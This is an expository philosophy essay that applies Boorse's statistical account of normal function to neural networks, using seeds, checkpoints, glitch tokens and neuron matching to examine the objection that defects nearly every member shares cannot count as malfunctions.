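# The common-malfunction objection to statistical accounts of normal function in neural networks

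## The statistical account of normal function, applied to neural networks

In the philosophy of medicine and biology, the statistical account of normal function holds that a part of an organism malfunctions when it does its typical job much less well than is typical for organisms of its kind. The common-malfunction objection is that a defect nearly everyone has, such as tooth decay, could then never count as a malfunction. The same worry arises for neural networks because engineers often judge a network by comparing it with other networks, which may share its flaws. *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse 1977) gave the statistical account its standard form. Boorse had human bodies in mind, so the account has to be adapted to apply to networks.

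### Where the norm comes from

"The heart pumps blood" describes a cause and its effect. "The function of the heart is to pump blood" seems to add a standard, because a heart that stops pumping has failed at something, whereas a stone that stops rolling has not. It is puzzling where this standard comes from, since a physical description of the stopped heart could be complete without mentioning failure.

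Philosophers have offered several accounts of what a part is supposed to do. On the statistical account, it is supposed to contribute to its bearer's goals in the way such parts typically do, and about as well. On the selected-effect account, it is supposed to have whatever effect led selection to favour earlier parts of its type. On the design account, which people mostly apply to artefacts, it is supposed to do what its makers or users intend or specify. The first two accounts give much the same answer for an ordinary human heart, since pumping blood is typical of hearts and selection favoured it.

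The word "normal" has a similar ambiguity. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), a paper on machine intelligence, distinguishes normal in the sense of average from normal in the sense of working in accordance with a design. Boorse proposed, roughly, that medicine can derive the second sense from the first. Averaging over enough frogs, leaving out individual quirks and injuries, gives a picture of how a frog works. He called this picture the species design, though it involves no designer.

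### The four clauses

Boorse started from the medical truism that health is the absence of disease, and tried to say what a disease is without going in a circle. He used "disease" very broadly, so that it takes in broken bones, birth defects and gunshot wounds as well as malaria. In plain words, his four clauses are these:

1. The reference class, meaning the group with which to compare an organism, is a natural class of organisms with one functional design: an age group of one sex of one species.
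2. A part's normal function is the contribution it typically makes, within that class, to its bearer's own survival and reproduction.
3. An organism is healthy when every internal part is ready to perform all its normal functions, on the occasions that typically call for them, with at least typical efficiency.
4. A disease is an internal state that reduces one or more of those abilities below typical efficiency.

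The fourth clause is what "malfunction" amounts to on the statistical account. (Boorse later in the paper extended it to cover damage from the environment.)

In these clauses, statistics determine both what a part's function is and, separately, how well the part must perform it. Human lenses overwhelmingly help their owners by focusing light on the retina, so focusing light is the function of the lens, even though some people have cataracts. How sharply a particular lens must focus depends on how well the other lenses in the class focus.

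The second clause also depends on the idea of a goal. For Boorse, an organism has a goal when it tends to adjust its behaviour to changes around it in ways that keep producing the same result. Goals form a hierarchy. Cells make certain compounds, which helps muscles contract, which lets the animal catch prey or build a nest, which helps it survive and breed. A part's function is its contribution to the goals at the top of that hierarchy, so the heart has the function of pumping blood and not of making heart sounds, although it does both. The contribution also has to be typical. If a squirrel catches its tail in a crack and so avoids being run over, that does not give squirrel tails the function of protecting against cars.

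Boorse conceded that nature does not fully determine which of an organism's goals is the highest. The same behaviour may serve the individual, its genes, its species and the local ecology, and biologists in different fields choose different ones. He chose individual survival and reproduction because physiology textbooks seem to assume them. This concession looks minor for bodies but matters much more for neural networks.

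The third clause refers to readiness because most functions are performed only on certain occasions. People sweat when they get hot, and blood clots after a wound. A haemophiliac protected from every cut may never bleed dangerously, but he still has a disease, because his blood is not ready to clot. Boorse treats which occasions are typical as another empirical fact about the reference class.

### The efficiency curve

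Take one function, measure how efficiently each member of the reference class performs it, and plot how many members fall at each level. For many functions the result is a hump with a tail on either side. Performance is normal, in Boorse's words, when it lies "within or above" a chosen central region, and abnormal when it falls more than a certain distance below the mean. If μ is the mean efficiency and σ the standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely values spread around their mean), a natural way to write the rule is that a member with efficiency *e* malfunctions when

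*e* < μ − *k*σ

Boorse did not give such a formula, and his theory does not specify the value of *k*. He said the distance can only be a convention, like any statistical cutoff on a continuous quantity. He thought this did little harm, since most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard.

The rule is one-sided, so superior performance is never a disease. A distance runner's heart lies far from the mean, but on the good side. The axis measures efficiency rather than amount. An overactive thyroid falls in the lower tail because excess hormone interferes with the body's goals just as too little would. The distribution is for a single species, so people do not have night blindness merely because cats see better in the dark.

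Boorse meant his account to be free of values. Whether a state is a disease depends on causes and frequencies, not on whether it is bad for anyone or whether a doctor should treat it. Cowpox is a disease even when catching it saves someone from smallpox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* treats Boorse as the most influential naturalist in a long dispute between naturalists and constructivists. Naturalists hold that science can discover which bodily processes malfunction. Constructivists reply that people first judge a condition harmful or abnormal, then call whatever process causes it a malfunction. If the naturalists are right and their method carries over to neural networks, an engineer could find malfunctions in a network by measurement alone.

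### Parameters, components, seeds and checkpoints

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs the network on data and changes the parameters slightly at each step to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. The parameters belong to the network's components. A language model is a stack of layers, each typically containing attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. To find out what a component contributes, researchers often ablate it, replacing its output with zero or an average value, and see what changes.

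Training also involves chance. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, chiefly the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a test in which only the seed changed, with the same data, recipe and number of steps. The scores varied between runs by about twice the ±3.4 percentage points of uncertainty that come from testing on a sample of 1,000 questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Substantial differences remained when the data order was the same and only the starting values varied. A single recipe therefore yields the kind of population that the statistical account needs, one whose members vary in performance.

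A checkpoint is a copy of a network's parameters saved at one moment of training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) includes ten training runs at each of five model sizes, the largest with 410 million parameters. Each run has 154 checkpoints, from the untrained network to the end of training at step 143,000.

### Translating the clauses

No one seems to have published an application of Boorse's theory to machine learning, so the translation here has no precedent. Some researchers have proposed medical classifications of AI disorders, but not on the basis of his theory. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), by Watson and Hessami, lists 32 dysfunctions and defines a pathology as a persistent, maladaptive deviation from "normative or intended operation", which is closer to a design standard than a statistical one. *M-CARE* (2026) groups 20 cases by the mechanism that causes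 them.

The closest account is in *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026). Jeong criticizes his own earlier experiment for comparing models with one another without establishing what is normal. He wants to know, for instance, how many standard deviations a model's reactivity lies above the mean for models of its class. This provides most of the efficiency curve but not the function, since reactivity is a temperament and not a contribution to any goal. One of Jeong's conditions for calling a trait a disorder is also nearly the opposite of Boorse's view, because it requires the trait to depart from the model's own baseline "rather than from a population norm".

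For neural networks, the reference class is a set of models, training runs or checkpoints. Runs that differ only in seed are probably the best match for organisms of one functional design. A checkpoint's training step can serve as its age. Boorse made the class relative to age because babies who cannot walk are not ill, and the same reasoning should apply to a network early in training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that their models began to give non-random answers only at around step 1,000. A checkpoint from step 500 that answers at chance is therefore normal for its age, but one from step 143,000 that answers at chance on an easy task probably is not.

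Under the statistical account, a network component's normal function is its typical effect on a stated goal. If *S* is the network's score on that goal, the simplest measure of that effect is *S* with the component intact minus *S* with the component ablated.

On this account, a network is healthy if every component is ready to make its typical contributions, at typical efficiency, on the kinds of input that typically call for them. If addition is typical of its class, a network that has lost the ability to add is malfunctioning even if no user ever asks for a sum. The restriction to typical occasions also rules out some diagnoses. Jeong first diagnosed a disorder in Mistral 7B, a small language model, because of its extreme behaviour in a simulated struggle for survival. He later withdrew the diagnosis, arguing that a cardiologist does not diagnose heart disease from an irregular beat at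 maximum exertion on a treadmill. Boorse's third clause gives the same result, because a simulated struggle for survival is not a typical occasion for a language model.

Malfunction, finally, becomes an efficiency more than *k* standard deviations below the mean of the class.

### One poor run among twenty

Suppose a laboratory trains twenty networks from one recipe, changing only the seed, and states that the goal is a high score on a certain benchmark. Nine networks score 0.150, one scores 0.154 and nine score 0.158. The twentieth scores 0.130 because its training error rose sharply halfway through and it never recovered. These scores are invented, but their scale is realistic. *ReScraper* (2026), a paper on cleaning web text for training, reports a mean score of 0.154 and a standard deviation of 0.0039 for five runs of a 400-million-parameter model that differed only in seed.

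The mean of all twenty is 0.1528 and the standard deviation is about 0.0065. With *k* = 2, the cut-off is 0.1528 − 2 × 0.0065, or about 0.140. The damaged run is 3.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule flags it. The runs at 0.150 are less than half a standard deviation below the mean and pass, which seems right, since they were affected only by ordinary chance. The lowest of the five real runs in *ReScraper*, at 0.148, was about 1.4 standard deviations below its mean, so it would pass too. The damaged run is included in the class, so it lowers the mean and widens the spread. Measured against the other nineteen alone, it would be more than six standard deviations below the mean. With one bad run in twenty, the rule flags it either way.

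Van der Wal and colleagues did something close to this with real networks. They standardised the final accuracies of the ten runs at each network size, on four tasks, and looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the mean. They found only two, both of the largest size, and these were also the only runs whose training error had spiked. This supports the statistical approach, because the spikes are evidence of trouble that does not depend on comparing scores. However, their rule was two-sided, so it would also have picked out an unusually accurate run, which Boorse's rule would not.

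### Where the translation is strained

A benchmark score measures the whole network, but the clauses of the account apply to its parts. Boorse insisted on this difference. A man who cannot lift a heavy weight may be of ordinary build, or he may be a strong man with Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands, and a doctor cannot tell which from the lift alone. A low score is likewise a symptom, and applying the account strictly would mean finding the component that underperforms.

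Matching components across individuals is harder in networks than in bodies. The pancreas is in roughly the same place from one person to the next, but swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's computation unchanged, so neurons in the same position may do different jobs in two training runs with different seeds. Researchers therefore have to match components by what they do, and a component that has stopped doing its job is hard to identify as the one that should be doing it. Redundancy also makes functions harder to detect. Jeong interfered with ten components of Google's Gemma-2-2B in three ways each, on one factual prompt, and the model's predicted next word never changed. By that test alone, none of the ten has much of a function, though the model plainly needs some of them.

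The choice of goal is a more serious difficulty. A network does not survive or reproduce in Boorse's sense, so someone has to choose what its parts contribute to, such as low training error, accuracy on a benchmark, or usefulness to customers. That choice can change what counts as normal. In *Physics of Language Models*, some measures were fairly stable across seeds while accuracy on others varied widely, so a run could be an outlier relative to one goal and typical relative to another. Boorse could correctly reply that once someone has picked the goal, what contributes to it is a matter of fact. But physiologists did not have to invent the frog's goals. An engineer who picks a benchmark has already said something about what the network is for, so the statistical account now relies a little on the design account.

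The account also requires a choice of reference class, which may be a problem even for the original theory. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, points out that if heavy drinkers formed a separate class, their damaged livers would count as normal. Boorse therefore needs a reason to allow classes based on age and sex but not on drinking. The reason cannot be that heavy drinkers are ill, because the theory is supposed to explain illness. Kingma examines his terms "natural", "uniform" and "design", and finds no empirical fact behind any of them that would make women a reference class but not people with Down's syndrome. She concludes that the choice of class is evaluative, although the theory may be factual once that choice is made.

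Neural networks lack even a customary list of reference classes. Jeong compared Gemma-2-2B with two models of similar size, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. Gemma spread its activity evenly over its layers, while Llama concentrated nearly all of it in the first two feed-forward blocks. Llama therefore looks diseased if Gemma is the standard, but Gemma looks wasteful when judged against Llama. Jeong advises comparing a model only with its own earlier state or with a well-defined population from the same architectural family. This rules out some bad comparisons, but it still allows other training runs of the same recipe, the wider family and earlier checkpoints as reference classes, and the same network can fall below the cut-off in one class and above it in another.

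## The objection from conditions that nearly everyone has

Boorse raised the objection himself. Medical texts count some conditions as diseases even though they are typical of the whole population, or of one sex or age group. He listed tooth decay, lung irritation, atherosclerosis (the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries) and benign enlargement of the prostate in old men. If nearly every old man has an enlarged prostate, an old man with one functions about as well as is typical for his age and sex, so on the statistical account he has no disease, but doctors say he does. Boorse accepted that medicine is "prepared to view the entire reference class as functioning abnormally" and called these diseases an anomaly for his theory.

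The anomaly is awkward because, earlier in the same paper, he rejected the simpler idea that being healthy just means being statistically normal. He did so partly because unhealthy conditions, such as atherosclerosis and tooth decay, can be typical. His own theory also takes its standard of performance from the population, so the same examples count against it.

Boorse thought such cases were too few to show which explanation of them was right. Later writers have added more. *Evolution, dysfunction and disease*, a defence of the selected-effect account, mentions body lice, which nearly all humans carried in the fairly recent past, and type II diabetes, which could become typical of some populations if obesity keeps rising. It also discusses osteoarthritis, in which cartilage wears away until bone rubs against bone. If marked osteoarthritis is typical at 80, Boorse's age-based reference classes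 make it normal at that age. A condition that is rare among people in general can thus be typical within a narrower reference class. Similarly, a fault that is rare among all neural networks might be present in nearly every network trained with one recipe.

### Losing a function and performing it badly

There are really two objections here, and they concern different clauses of Boorse's theory.

The universal version concerns the clause that defines a function. Suppose a disease leaves nearly all human eyes unable to see. Eyes would no longer typically contribute anything by seeing, so for Boorse seeing would no longer be their function. The theory therefore implies that a blind eye would not be failing at anything, but not that it would see well enough.

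Schwartz (2007, *Defining Dysfunction*) attributes this kind of objection to Millikan (1989, *In Defense of Proper Functions*) and Neander (1991, *Functions as Selected Effects*). Millikan starts from the claim that people sort many things by what they are for rather than by what they can do. A can opener that won't open a can is still a can opener. Saying that typical can openers work doesn't explain how the broken one came to belong to the same category. Typical members may also fail, and the typical mating display, for example, may attract no mate.

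Millikan also discusses theorists who say that what matters is how a thing behaves under normal conditions. If these are the conditions that mice are in on average, then throwing every mouse except one, called Amos, into outer space would change what is normal for Amos, and the main disposition left to him would be to explode. Her target is the idea of normal conditions, not the frequency of disease, but the difficulty is similar because the standard for Amos changes when something happens to the other mice, even if Amos stays the same.

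However, Boorse's theory seems right about some universal inabilities. Humans cannot regrow severed limbs or make their own vitamin C, and medicine does not treat either inability as a disease. Boorse saw this as a success of his account. If our species regrew its limbs, he said, a person who couldn't do so would count as diseased. But the theory treats universal blindness the same way, because on his account a contribution that almost nobody makes is not a function.

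The obvious difference is that human eyes used to see, whereas human arms never grew back. Millikan and Neander both think that what a part is supposed to do depends on its history. A defender of Boorse might look for a difference in the present instead, since a blind eye may still closely resemble a working one. Millikan doubts that resemblance is enough, since a piece of driftwood can closely resemble an oar without being one.

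The common version of the objection takes a part's function as given and concerns how well the part has to perform it. Schwartz introduces it with a 70-year-old patient, Mr Smith. After a heart attack, his ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pushes out at each beat, stayed at around 50%, which is below the average of 60% but still in the normal range. Then it fell to 20%, and fluid began leaking from the veins in his lungs. If this puts him in the bottom 1% of men his age, the statistical account correctly classifies his heart as malfunctioning. But Schwartz argues that if 10% or 20% of these men had hearts as weak as his, the account would classify such hearts as normal, even if every man with such a heart suffered as Mr Smith does.

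In this example, hearts still pump blood and pumping is still their typical contribution, so their function is not in doubt. The weak hearts are also a minority. The objection applies to anyone who uses frequency to separate low-normal performance from malfunction, including any selected-effect theorist who does.

Schwartz also gives real cases of common dysfunction. More than 30% of dogs in some breeds have hip dysplasia, a serious dysfunction of the hip joint. More than 17% of men over 70 have serious urinary problems from an enlarged prostate, and less demanding definitions raise the figure to as much as 28%. Dementia of the Alzheimer's type affects 16% of people over 85. But Schwartz says he knows of no disease that is actually universal. This need not conflict with Boorse's list, because the conditions on it, though very widespread, mostly reduce a function without abolishing it. Decayed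 teeth can still chew, and narrowed arteries still carry blood. In medicine, the pure universal version, where nearly every part of some type has stopped doing its job, seems to be a thought experiment.

### Why a common failure hides itself

Schwartz's claim about Mr Smith depends on the shape of the distribution. He assumes a bell curve, on which only about 2.3% of a population lies more than two standard deviations below the mean. But sick hearts may form a cluster well away from the healthy ones.

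Suppose the healthy hearts have a mean ejection fraction of 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the sick hearts are all at 20%. (All figures except the two ejection fractions are invented.) If 1% of the men are sick, a cut-off two standard deviations below the mean for all the men is about 47%, and the rule easily flags the sick hearts. If 10% are sick, the cut-off falls to about 30%, but the rule still flags them, so Schwartz's claim is too strong in this case. If 20% are sick, the cut-off is about 19%, and the rule counts the sick hearts as normal.

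The sick hearts lower the cut-off by pulling down the mean and by increasing the standard deviation, which moves the cut-off further below the mean. Once enough hearts are sick, the cut-off drops below all of them.

Whatever a population's distribution, a cut-off *k* standard deviations below the mean can classify at most 1/(1 + *k*²) of the population as malfunctioning. This maximum is the cut-off's prevalence ceiling, and it follows from Cantelli's inequality.

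Let μ be the mean and σ the standard deviation, and suppose that a share *p* of the population lies at least *k*σ below μ. Call the average distance of this group below the mean *d*, so that *d* ≥ *k*σ. Distances above and below a mean cancel out, so the rest of the population must lie above the mean by *pd*/(1 − *p*) on average. The variance σ² is the average squared distance from the mean. In any group, the average of the squared distances is at least the square of the average distance, so

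σ² ≥ *p* *d*² + (1 − *p*) × (*pd*/(1 − *p*))² = *p* *d*²/(1 − *p*)

Since *d* ≥ *k*σ, the right-hand side is at least *p* *k*²σ²/(1 − *p*). Dividing by σ² gives 1 ≥ *p* *k*²/(1 − *p*), which rearranges to

*p* ≤ 1/(1 + *k*²)

The rule can therefore flag at most 20% of a population for *k* = 2 and 10% for *k* = 3. Most populations stay well below these limits. On a bell curve, the rule flags 2.3% for *k* = 2 and about 0.1% for *k* = 3. If performance is spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value, even the worst member is only about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule with *k* = 2 flags no one.

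### One hundred models

A trait that either works or fails comes closest to the ceiling. Give each network a score of 1 if it can do some task and 0 if it can't, and let *p* be the share that fail. The mean is 1 − *p* and the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The failing networks are 1 − *p* below the mean, and dividing this by the standard deviation gives

√((1 − *p*)/*p*)

standard deviations. This is at least *k* only when *p* ≤ 1/(1 + *k*²), the same ceiling as before. (At exactly 20% the failing networks lie on the cut-off for *k* = 2, so a rule that flags only what is below the cut-off lets them pass.) The scores 0 and 1 make no difference to the result. With any other two scores, the distance and the standard deviation both change by the same factor.

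The table shows what happens when 15, 30 or 90 out of 100 language models cannot reliably add two long numbers.

| Failing models | Mean | Standard deviation | Cut-off for *k* = 2 | Failing models' distance below the mean | Sound models' distance above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 2.4 standard deviations | 0.4 standard deviations |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.46 | −0.22 | 1.5 standard deviations | 0.7 standard deviations |
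| 90 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.50 | 0.3 standard deviations | 3.0 standard deviations |

The rule flags the failing models when there are 15 of them but not when there are 30, because the cut-off is then below zero and no model can score that low. All 30 models fail completely at addition, so the common version requires only a large enough failing minority, and not Schwartz's condition that the function is reduced rather than lost.

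When 90 models fail, the ten that can add are the unusual ones. Boorse's one-sided rule doesn't flag them, but a two-sided detector set at two standard deviations, like the one van der Wal and colleagues used, would flag them and pass the 90 that can't add. When between 20% and 80% of the models fail, such a detector flags nothing, and an engineer who relied on it would conclude that all the models were fine.

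Schwartz's figure of 30% for hip dysplasia is above the ceiling for *k* = 2, so a rule with *k* = 2 could not flag every case, whatever the distribution of hip function. The figures of 17% for prostate disease and 16% for Alzheimer's disease are just below the ceiling, so the same rule could in principle flag every case of either disease if healthy people differed very little in the relevant function. With *k* = 3, the rule would miss some cases of each of the three conditions.

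### Other cut-offs

Boorse said the distance below the mean is a matter of convention, so he could choose a smaller *k*. To flag 30 failures in 100, *k* has to be below about 1.53. But the same convention would apply to functions with a bell-shaped distribution, and *k* = 1.5 flags about 7% of the population for each of these. Someone with ten such functions that vary independently would have about a 50% chance of at least one malfunction. To flag 90 failures in 100, *k* has to be below one third, which flags about 37% of the population on a bell curve. Schwartz points out that nobody could accept a rule that made every below-average organ dysfunctional, and this rule comes fairly close to doing so.

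A fixed-percentile rule does worse. If a part malfunctions when its efficiency is below the 5th percentile of the class, then by definition at most 5% of the class can malfunction. The rule would miss even the 15 failing models, because the 5th percentile is a score of 0 and no model scores lower. On a continuous distribution, it would also always flag the bottom 5%, however well they perform. Schwartz calls this the problem of healthy populations. If the ejection fractions of all 20-year-old men were between 50% and 70%, the men with the lowest values would still count as diseased.

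Distance from the median is a better choice. The median is the middle value, so it stays at 1 when 30 of the 100 models fail, and the failures remain one point below it. At most half of a population can lie below its median, so a rule of this kind can count no more than 50% as malfunctioning. Boorse wrote of distance from the mean, but switching to the median would be a small change to his theory, and it could allow the theory to count all three of Schwartz's medical examples as malfunctions. The common version of the objection is therefore partly an objection to using the mean.

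Using the median does not help detect a flaw that nearly every model has. When 90 models fail, the median is 0 and the failing models match it exactly. Changing the cut-off will not help as long as the middle of the present population sets the standard.

### The argument for neural networks

Suppose that nearly every language model in some class loses track of its instructions partway through a long document, because a component that could carry them forward hardly does so. The objection can then take the following form:

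1. Nearly every network in the reference class has this flaw, which leaves one of its components contributing little or nothing to a stated goal.
2. A component malfunctions only if it performs one of its functions much less efficiently than is typical.
3. The present members of the reference class alone determine which contributions are functions and what efficiency is typical.
4. So the flaw is not a malfunction.
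5. But the flaw is a malfunction.

Statement 4 follows from the first three. If the component typically contributes nothing, it has no function to fail at, and if it typically contributes a little, contributing a little is normal. Statement 4 contradicts statement 5, so at least one of statements 1, 2, 3 and 5 is false. Critics of the statistical account reject 2 or 3. The common version replaces "nearly every network" with "more than a fifth of the networks" and defines "much less" as more than two standard deviations below the mean. The prevalence ceiling then implies that the flaw cannot count as a malfunction in every network that has it.

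Boorse's replies deny three premises. He argues first that a condition may be widespread without being typical of any one location, as when most people have some tooth decay but no one spot on the teeth is usually decayed. If so, premise 1 is false once it refers to a specific part. He also extended his definition so that damage from the environment counts as disease even when everyone has it. This denies premise 2, which requires that falling below typical efficiency be the only way to malfunction. Third, he accepts the theory's verdict and rejects premise 5. In a passage from 2002 that *Evolution, dysfunction and disease* quotes, he says that medicine is wrong, and that atherosclerosis is pathological only when it is excessive for the person's age.

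Most of the rival positions deny premise 3, but they replace it with different claims. On the selected-effect account, past selection determines a component's function, so every component of a type can fail at once. *Evolution, dysfunction and disease* describes such a case as an epidemic of dysfunction. This answers the universal version, but it does not yet specify how weak a heart must be to count as malfunctioning. The paper concedes that philosophers who favour the account have neglected this question, but argues that evolutionary biology has the means to answer it.

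Schwartz's remedy concerns the other half of premise 3. He lets the consequences of poor performance help determine where normal efficiency ends, so a common condition with serious effects can still be a malfunction. The account could also include earlier members of the class, so that a recent epidemic does not change the standard. *Statistical theories of functions and the problem of epidemic disease* (Kraemer 2013) offers a new statistical theory meant to deal with epidemic and universal diseases, but defines the normal range as two standard deviations either side of the mean. The 20% ceiling applies to whichever population is used to calculate that mean, so the theory presumably needs something besides the cut-off to count a very common disease as a disease.

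The design account judges normal function by what the makers or users intend instead of by comparison with a population. Schwartz gives the example of a cheap laser printer model that prints eight to twelve pages a minute. The manufacturer's specifications, the advertising and what buyers generally understand determine which of these speeds are normal. If a faulty part slowed every printer of that model to three pages a minute, comparing the printers with one another would not reveal the fault, but all of them would fall short of the specification.

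One can also keep the whole statistical account and deny premise 5 for a particular trait. Perhaps losing track of instructions in a long document is a limit on what networks of this kind can do, like the human inability to regrow a limb, rather than a failure of some part, like blindness. Premise 1, by contrast, is a claim about frequency, and testing it means counting how many networks share the flaw.

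## Boorse's defence by location, by environment and by accepting the verdict

Counting how many networks share a flaw requires deciding what to count, and Boorse's first reply to his own anomaly depends on that choice. "Nearly everyone has tooth decay" counts people with decay somewhere in the mouth. But his theory requires every part of the body to do its typical job, and a part can be much smaller than a mouth.

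Boorse compares tooth decay with vitiligo, a disease in which patches of skin lose their pigment. Pigment typically absorbs ultraviolet light all over the body, so a pale patch fails to perform a typical function of skin at that spot. If every adult had one such patch, each in a different place, every adult would have the disease, but almost everyone's skin would still work at any given spot.

The same reasoning applies to teeth, where dentists count 128 surfaces on a set of 28. If everyone had six decayed surfaces scattered at random, any one surface would be decayed in about 5% of people, well under the 20% prevalence ceiling for a cut-off two standard deviations below the mean. If a sound surface scores 1 and a decayed one scores 0, a decayed surface is about 4.5 standard deviations below the mean for that surface. The rule therefore flags every cavity, even though everyone has some.

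Emphysema, which destroys the walls of the lungs' small air spaces, may be a real case of this kind. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, cites a pathology textbook on its "irregular" form. A careful search at autopsy finds at least one such scar in most lungs, usually from damage that caused no symptoms. If the scars are in different places in different people, each is a local failure, although most people have one. Boorse is happy with this result, since he thinks every human body contains some pathology.

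However, teeth do not decay at random. Suppose most adults had decay in the chewing groove of one particular molar. The theory would then count decay in that groove as normal but the same decay on a front tooth as a disease. Boorse allows for this by saying his reply works unless specific places are typically decayed. He also concedes that it fails for conditions that are spread evenly, such as lung irritation from polluted air or the thickening of arteries after a certain age, because no spot is unusual if everyone has the condition everywhere. He called the reply "if not sophistical, inadequate" as an explanation of why medicine accepts universal diseases.

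The reply also depends on how finely one divides the body. Boorse usually counts even a single dead cell as pathology, though trivial. But he makes an exception for sperm. A healthy man's ejaculate contains roughly 300 million of them, and they cannot all be ready to win the race to the egg, so he treats the whole ejaculate as the part with the function. He cites a medical handbook that counts a sample as normal if fewer than a quarter of the sperm are dead. Otherwise, he says, we would have to accept a kind of pathology as inherent in the design of mammals.

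### Tokens that a model rarely saw

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called its vocabulary. Each token has its own row of numbers in a table, and training adjusts that row when the token appears. Developers sometimes build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. Some tokens then rarely appear in training, and the model never learns what to do with them. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token in the vocabulary of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When users asked one version of GPT-3 to repeat the name, it answered "distribute".

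Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find such under-trained tokens, also called glitch tokens. They looked for rows of numbers with signs of too little training, then asked each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of its vocabulary. They counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% when it was the right answer. They found such tokens in a wide range of openly available models, typically making up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The flaw therefore resembles tooth decay, since models commonly have it somewhere but most of their tokens are fine.

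The location reply works only if different models tend to fail on different tokens. Suppose 100 models share a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and each mishandles 250 of them, or 0.5%. If the affected tokens vary randomly between models, a given token fails in one model out of 200 on average. Each failure is then rare for that token and can count as a malfunction on the statistical account, even though every model has 250 such failures. But if all 100 models were trained on the same text, the same 250 tokens would be rare for every model. Mishandling them would be typical, and the location reply would fail.

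Real models are somewhere in between. Land and Bartolo found that models with the same vocabulary could differ considerably in how many under-trained tokens they had, which suggests that the training data also matters. This makes the location reply uncomfortable, because a model's failure on a rare username would stop being a malfunction if other developers switched to the same training data, although nothing about the model would have changed.

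Models with different vocabularies raise another problem, because a token in one may not exist in the other, which leaves no shared location at which to compare them. Tokens for bytes, the units of eight binary digits in which computers store text, are one exception. Many vocabularies have a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, but 13 of these bytes never occur in valid text under UTF-8, the usual standard for encoding characters. Those 13 tokens therefore never appear in the training data of models that train only on valid text. Under the statistical account this is not a malfunction, and here the account seems right, because a part only has to be ready for typical occasions and these tokens have none.

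It also matters whether the part is a single row or the whole table. If it is the table, having half a percent of useless rows is typical and therefore normal, much as having some dead sperm is normal. But Boorse's reason for treating sperm as a group doesn't apply to rows. Three hundred million sperm cannot all fertilise one egg, whereas a developer could train every row properly or delete the tokens missing from the data. The single row seems the better choice, and the location reply depends on it.

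Some failures do not belong to any single row. Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, studied tokens that contain only part of a character's bytes. Models often failed to handle phrases made by pairing these tokens in combinations that rarely occur in real text, but did much better when the same phrases were tokenized differently. Each token in such a pair may work well alongside the tokens it usually appears with, so a search for faulty tokens could miss the problem. One could treat each pair as a location, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and almost none of them has a measurable typical level of performance.

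### Finding the same neuron in two networks

The location reply suits tokens unusually well because they have labels. Token number 4,000 is the same token in every model that uses the vocabulary, but neurons have no such labels. If every network in a class has some dead neurons, which give the same output whatever the input, we must find each dead neuron's place in the other networks before we can say that it is abnormal in that place.

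In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that recur across models trained from five different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models and measured how closely each neuron's activity followed that of each neuron in the other models. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs. So for at least 95% of neurons, this method finds no counterpart in other networks against which to judge how well the neuron works.

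The 1% to 5% of neurons that match are also a biased sample, because matching neurons by their behaviour leaves out the dead ones, which are the failures the comparison is meant to find. Dentists avoid this problem because they can identify a missing tooth from the gap between its neighbours. Something similar might work in a network if nearly all the other neurons matched, since the one left over in each of the other networks would probably be the dead neuron's counterpart. But with 95% or more unmatched, far too many are left over to identify the counterpart this way.

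Perhaps neurons are the wrong parts to compare. Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders, which are small auxiliary networks that break a model's activity down into a larger number of "features", in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's seed. In one large autoencoder, with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across seeds. Because the model was the same each time, the disagreement came entirely from the tool used to find its parts. Comparing two different models this way would add to the disagreement.

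For now, then, the location reply works best for parts that people label in advance, such as tokens.

### Injuries from outside

Boorse's second reply is a clause he added to his definition of disease in 1977, which counts any "limitation on functional ability caused by environmental agents" as a disease, even if everyone has it. He reasoned that a species design should describe the organism in itself, without the damage done by its environment. He admitted that the line between external and internal causes is a matter of degree, but biologists already draw it when they say that a trait is under genetic control.

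The clause covers lung irritation from polluted air, which the location reply could not. It also gives a second explanation of tooth decay, since bacteria that live in the mouth produce the acid that damages the enamel. But it does not cover universal conditions with internal causes. Boorse himself concluded that there can be no universal genetic disease. If a mutation that weakened the heart spread to the whole species, weak hearts would be normal. The clause also leaves out the parts of ageing that have internal causes. Boorse found this puzzling, because medical texts list some of the typical declines of old age as diseases but treat similar limitations in children as a normal stage of development.

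Stoellger (2023) reports in *Why It (Also) Matters What Infectious Disease Epidemiologists Call "Disease"* that Boorse offered to drop the clause in 1997 and abandoned it in 2014, remarking that it might not be worth the criticism it had provoked. Stoellger thinks the theory still needs something like it to deal with symptoms that are common or universal, but adds that even the original clause would not cover people who carry an infection without losing any function. For example, 55% of participants in one German study had antibodies to *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that stays in the body for life, usually without causing trouble.

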